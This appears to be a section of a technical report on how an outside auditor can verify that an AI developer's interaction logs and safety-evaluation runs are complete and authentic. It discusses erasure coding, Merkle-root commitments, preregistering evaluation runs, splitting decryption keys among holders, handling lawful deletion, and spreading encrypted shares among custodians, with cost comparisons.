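| Test | What the developer has done | Chance of missing it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pieces from each block | Made one block impossible to rebuild | 1 in a billion | The coding is correct and the developer could not predict the requests |
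| 3,000 records read | Falsified 0.1% of the records | 5% | The auditor recognizes a false record |
| Receipts for 0.1% of interactions | Dropped 1,000 records | 37% | Every interaction has a receipt |

Suppose the developer drops 1,000 records before committing and keeps everything else intact. The log will pass the test of coded pieces every time, and reading true records won't reveal the omission either. Only checking the receipts can reveal it, and that check misses it 37% of the time. A headline claim that the log passed a test with a one-in-a-billion error rate would be accurate but badly misleading.

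The 37% is the chance that the developer would pass if it had dropped 1,000 records, not the probability that records are missing. How likely the developer was to drop them depends on other evidence, such as its past conduct and what it had to gain.

### Auditing a small set of evaluation runs

Safety evaluations produce far less data than a month of customer traffic. Suppose the developer reports 400 runs of a test for dangerous abilities, with transcripts averaging 250 kilobytes, for a total of 100 megabytes, or about 25 million tokens. At a few dollars per million tokens, an AI model could read all of it for around a hundred dollars. Erasure coding would add nothing, because the auditor can ask for every transcript and check whether any are missing.

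It is much harder to find out whether the developer ran the test more than 400 times. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says that running another version of an AI experiment costs almost nothing, which makes it easy to keep trying until the results look good. It proposes that researchers fix the model, its settings and the exact prompts in advance, and disclose any pilot tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation registered its design publicly, or with a verifiable date, before finishing it. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that preregistration should be mandatory, and notes that AI research venues do not require it.

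The developer could register each evaluation run with the outside party that holds its Merkle roots. The outside party would number the registrations, and the developer would have to submit a result for each one by a deadline. If it registered 400 runs and submitted 397 results, it would have to explain the three missing results, and the auditor could count any unexplained run as a failure of the safety test.

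A developer could get around this by running the test secretly and registering it only if the results looked good. Choosing the random seeds after registration would stop the developer from reusing a lucky secret run, but it could still choose not to register a test that had gone badly in secret.

Compute accounting could reveal a large unreported training run, but it would probably miss a small evaluation. At about four bytes per token, the customer traffic in this example is 2.5 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as the 400 test runs used. If the accounts left 1% of the computing for that traffic unexplained, the gap could hide about 1,000 evaluations of that size. To make small evaluations detectable, the developer would need to run tests on separately metered machines, or send every request to an unreleased model through a gateway that someone else controls.

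### Encryption and withheld keys

Encryption is necessary in the worked audit because the 30,000 sampled pieces would otherwise expose about 1.5 million interactions. But encrypted pieces can pass the availability test even if the developer has destroyed the keys or refuses to hand them over.

The developer can reduce this risk by splitting each key among several outsiders. With three holders, for example, the key can be the height of a straight line at position 0, and each holder receives the line's height at a different position. Any two holders can work out the line and recover the key. A single holder learns nothing about the key, provided the developer chose the slope at random and used a finite field. Splitting 32-byte keys for a billion records would give each holder 32 gigabytes of shares.

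A dishonest developer could hand out worthless shares. The auditor can test for this by having the holders, rather than the developer, unlock the 3,000 records the auditor plans to read. If all of them open, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the keys are bad.

The developer must also commit to a fingerprint of each record's original text, mixed with a secret random value. Some forms of encryption let a person prepare data that decrypts to different texts under different keys. Without the fingerprint, a developer could later supply the key that reveals the more innocent text.

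### Secure review environments

A secure review environment lets an auditor search private records without receiving a copy. OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated one with EleutherAI, an AI research group. The auditor wrote a program and tested it on artificial data in the same format as the real data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the private data and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

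The demonstration did not settle how an auditor can verify that the program ran on the promised data. Merkle roots would help, because the program could fingerprint the records it read and compare the results with the deposited roots. The auditor would still need an independent operator or secure hardware to confirm that the program had run unchanged.

The auditor may also need privacy from the developer. A program that searches for a particular incident reveals what the auditor suspects, and in OpenMined's process the developer reads the program before it runs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) finds that most proposals protect only the developer's privacy. It suggests a neutral intermediary who could see both sides' information, but notes that developers would have to give up some control. Secure hardware might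 eventually replace the intermediary, but an early demonstration worked only for benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

### Lawful deletion

If the developer deletes a user's conversation by destroying its key, the outsiders who hold shares of that key must also destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable. If there are three holders and any two can recover the key, at least two must destroy their shares. The developer would first need legal advice on whether destroying a key counts as deleting the data.

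A developer could hide records by claiming that users had asked for their deletion. Suppose it has deleted the keys to 2% of the interactions at users' request, making about 60 of the 3,000 records in the auditor's sample unreadable. Counting all 60 as false would punish the developer for obeying the law, but ignoring them would let it delete anything embarrassing. The developer could deposit a dated notice of each deletion, and the auditor could check that a user really requested each of the 60. The proof of a request should contain as little personal data as possible.

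Some records must also be kept for a minimum time. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs from high-risk systems, unless data protection law requires otherwise. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed AI tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the Act, compares a company's stated retention period with that minimum. A stated policy doesn't show that the logs still exist, but the auditor could check by drawing a fresh sample of pieces each month until the six months are over. The six samples would total 180 gigabytes for each month of logs.

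### Spreading the pieces among several custodians

If a developer gives the pieces to independent custodians, it can no longer withhold the log on its own, because a large enough group of them can rebuild the log without the developer's help. This is called verifiable information dispersal, because each custodian can check that its share is correctly coded.

*Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (Nazirkhanova, Neu and Tse, 2021) describes a version for blockchains. The data's owner arranges the file as a table, commits to each column and extends every row with the same erasure code. Each custodian receives one column of the extended table and the commitments to the original columns. The commitments can be combined in the same way as the data, so the custodian can calculate what its column's commitment should be and check that the column matches. If it does, the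 custodian signs a receipt. Enough receipts form a certificate that the data can be recovered.

In one test, researchers spread a 22-megabyte file across 256 custodians, up to 85 of whom could be dishonest. The total stored and sent was about 70 megabytes, compared with 5.6 gigabytes for 256 full copies. Preparing the file took less than three seconds on 16 processor threads. At that speed, one such machine could process the month's 10-terabyte log in about 16 days, fast enough to keep up with the traffic.

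Suppose the developer uses ten custodians and wants the log to be recoverable even if three are dishonest. It codes the log so that any four shares can rebuild it, and obtains receipts from at least seven custodians. If three of those seven are lying, the other four can still rebuild the log. Each custodian stores 2.5 terabytes, for a total of 25 terabytes. Encryption prevents the custodians from reading their shares, and the developer can give shares of the decryption key to other parties.

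A certificate shows that custodians received the data, but some could delete it later. Nazirkhanova and colleagues designed their scheme for data that users need for only days or weeks, and did not address how to reward custodians for keeping it. An auditor who may need the log months later would have to keep sampling the custodians' shares.

### Depositing a full copy instead

The developer could avoid erasure coding by giving an encrypted copy of the log to one independent custodian. The custodian could compute the Merkle roots from its copy and confirm that they match the deposited ones, without being able to read any records. The developer could then no longer withhold the encrypted log by refusing to answer.

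A second copy of the log would take up 10 terabytes, the same amount that a Reed-Solomon code adds when it doubles the log. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing either would cost $200 a month. Keeping the latest six months of logs would raise this to $1,200 a month. Sending the copy would require a steady connection of about 31 megabits per second, which any AI developer could provide.

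| Arrangement | Storage added | Data sent out each month | Who can withhold the encrypted log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded log kept by the developer | 10 TB | 30 GB | The developer |
| Full copy with one custodian | 10 TB | 10 TB | The developer and the custodian together |
| Full copies with four custodians | 40 TB | 40 TB | The developer and all four custodians together |
| Coded shares with ten custodians, any four enough | 25 TB | 25 TB | The developer and at least seven custodians together |

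For a text log of this size, a full encrypted copy is the better choice if both sides trust one custodian. It is simpler, costs about the same and gives the auditor a stronger guarantee. The auditor would still have to read records and check receipts, because copying a log does not show whether it is accurate or complete.

Coding makes more sense if the developer refuses to let the whole log leave its premises, even in encrypted form. It might worry that a custodian would be breached or that someone would eventually obtain the keys. Sampling then exposes only 0.3% of the encrypted log and still reveals whether the developer has destroyed a block. Coding also saves storage when the developer has to use several custodians because no single one is trusted enough.

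The case for coding is stronger for larger logs. A log of a petabyte a month, perhaps because it included video, would need a connection of about 3 gigabits per second to copy and cost $20,000 a month to store at the same price. Keeping redundant pieces on the developer's own machines would require as much extra storage as a full copy, but the developer would only have to send the auditor a small sample.
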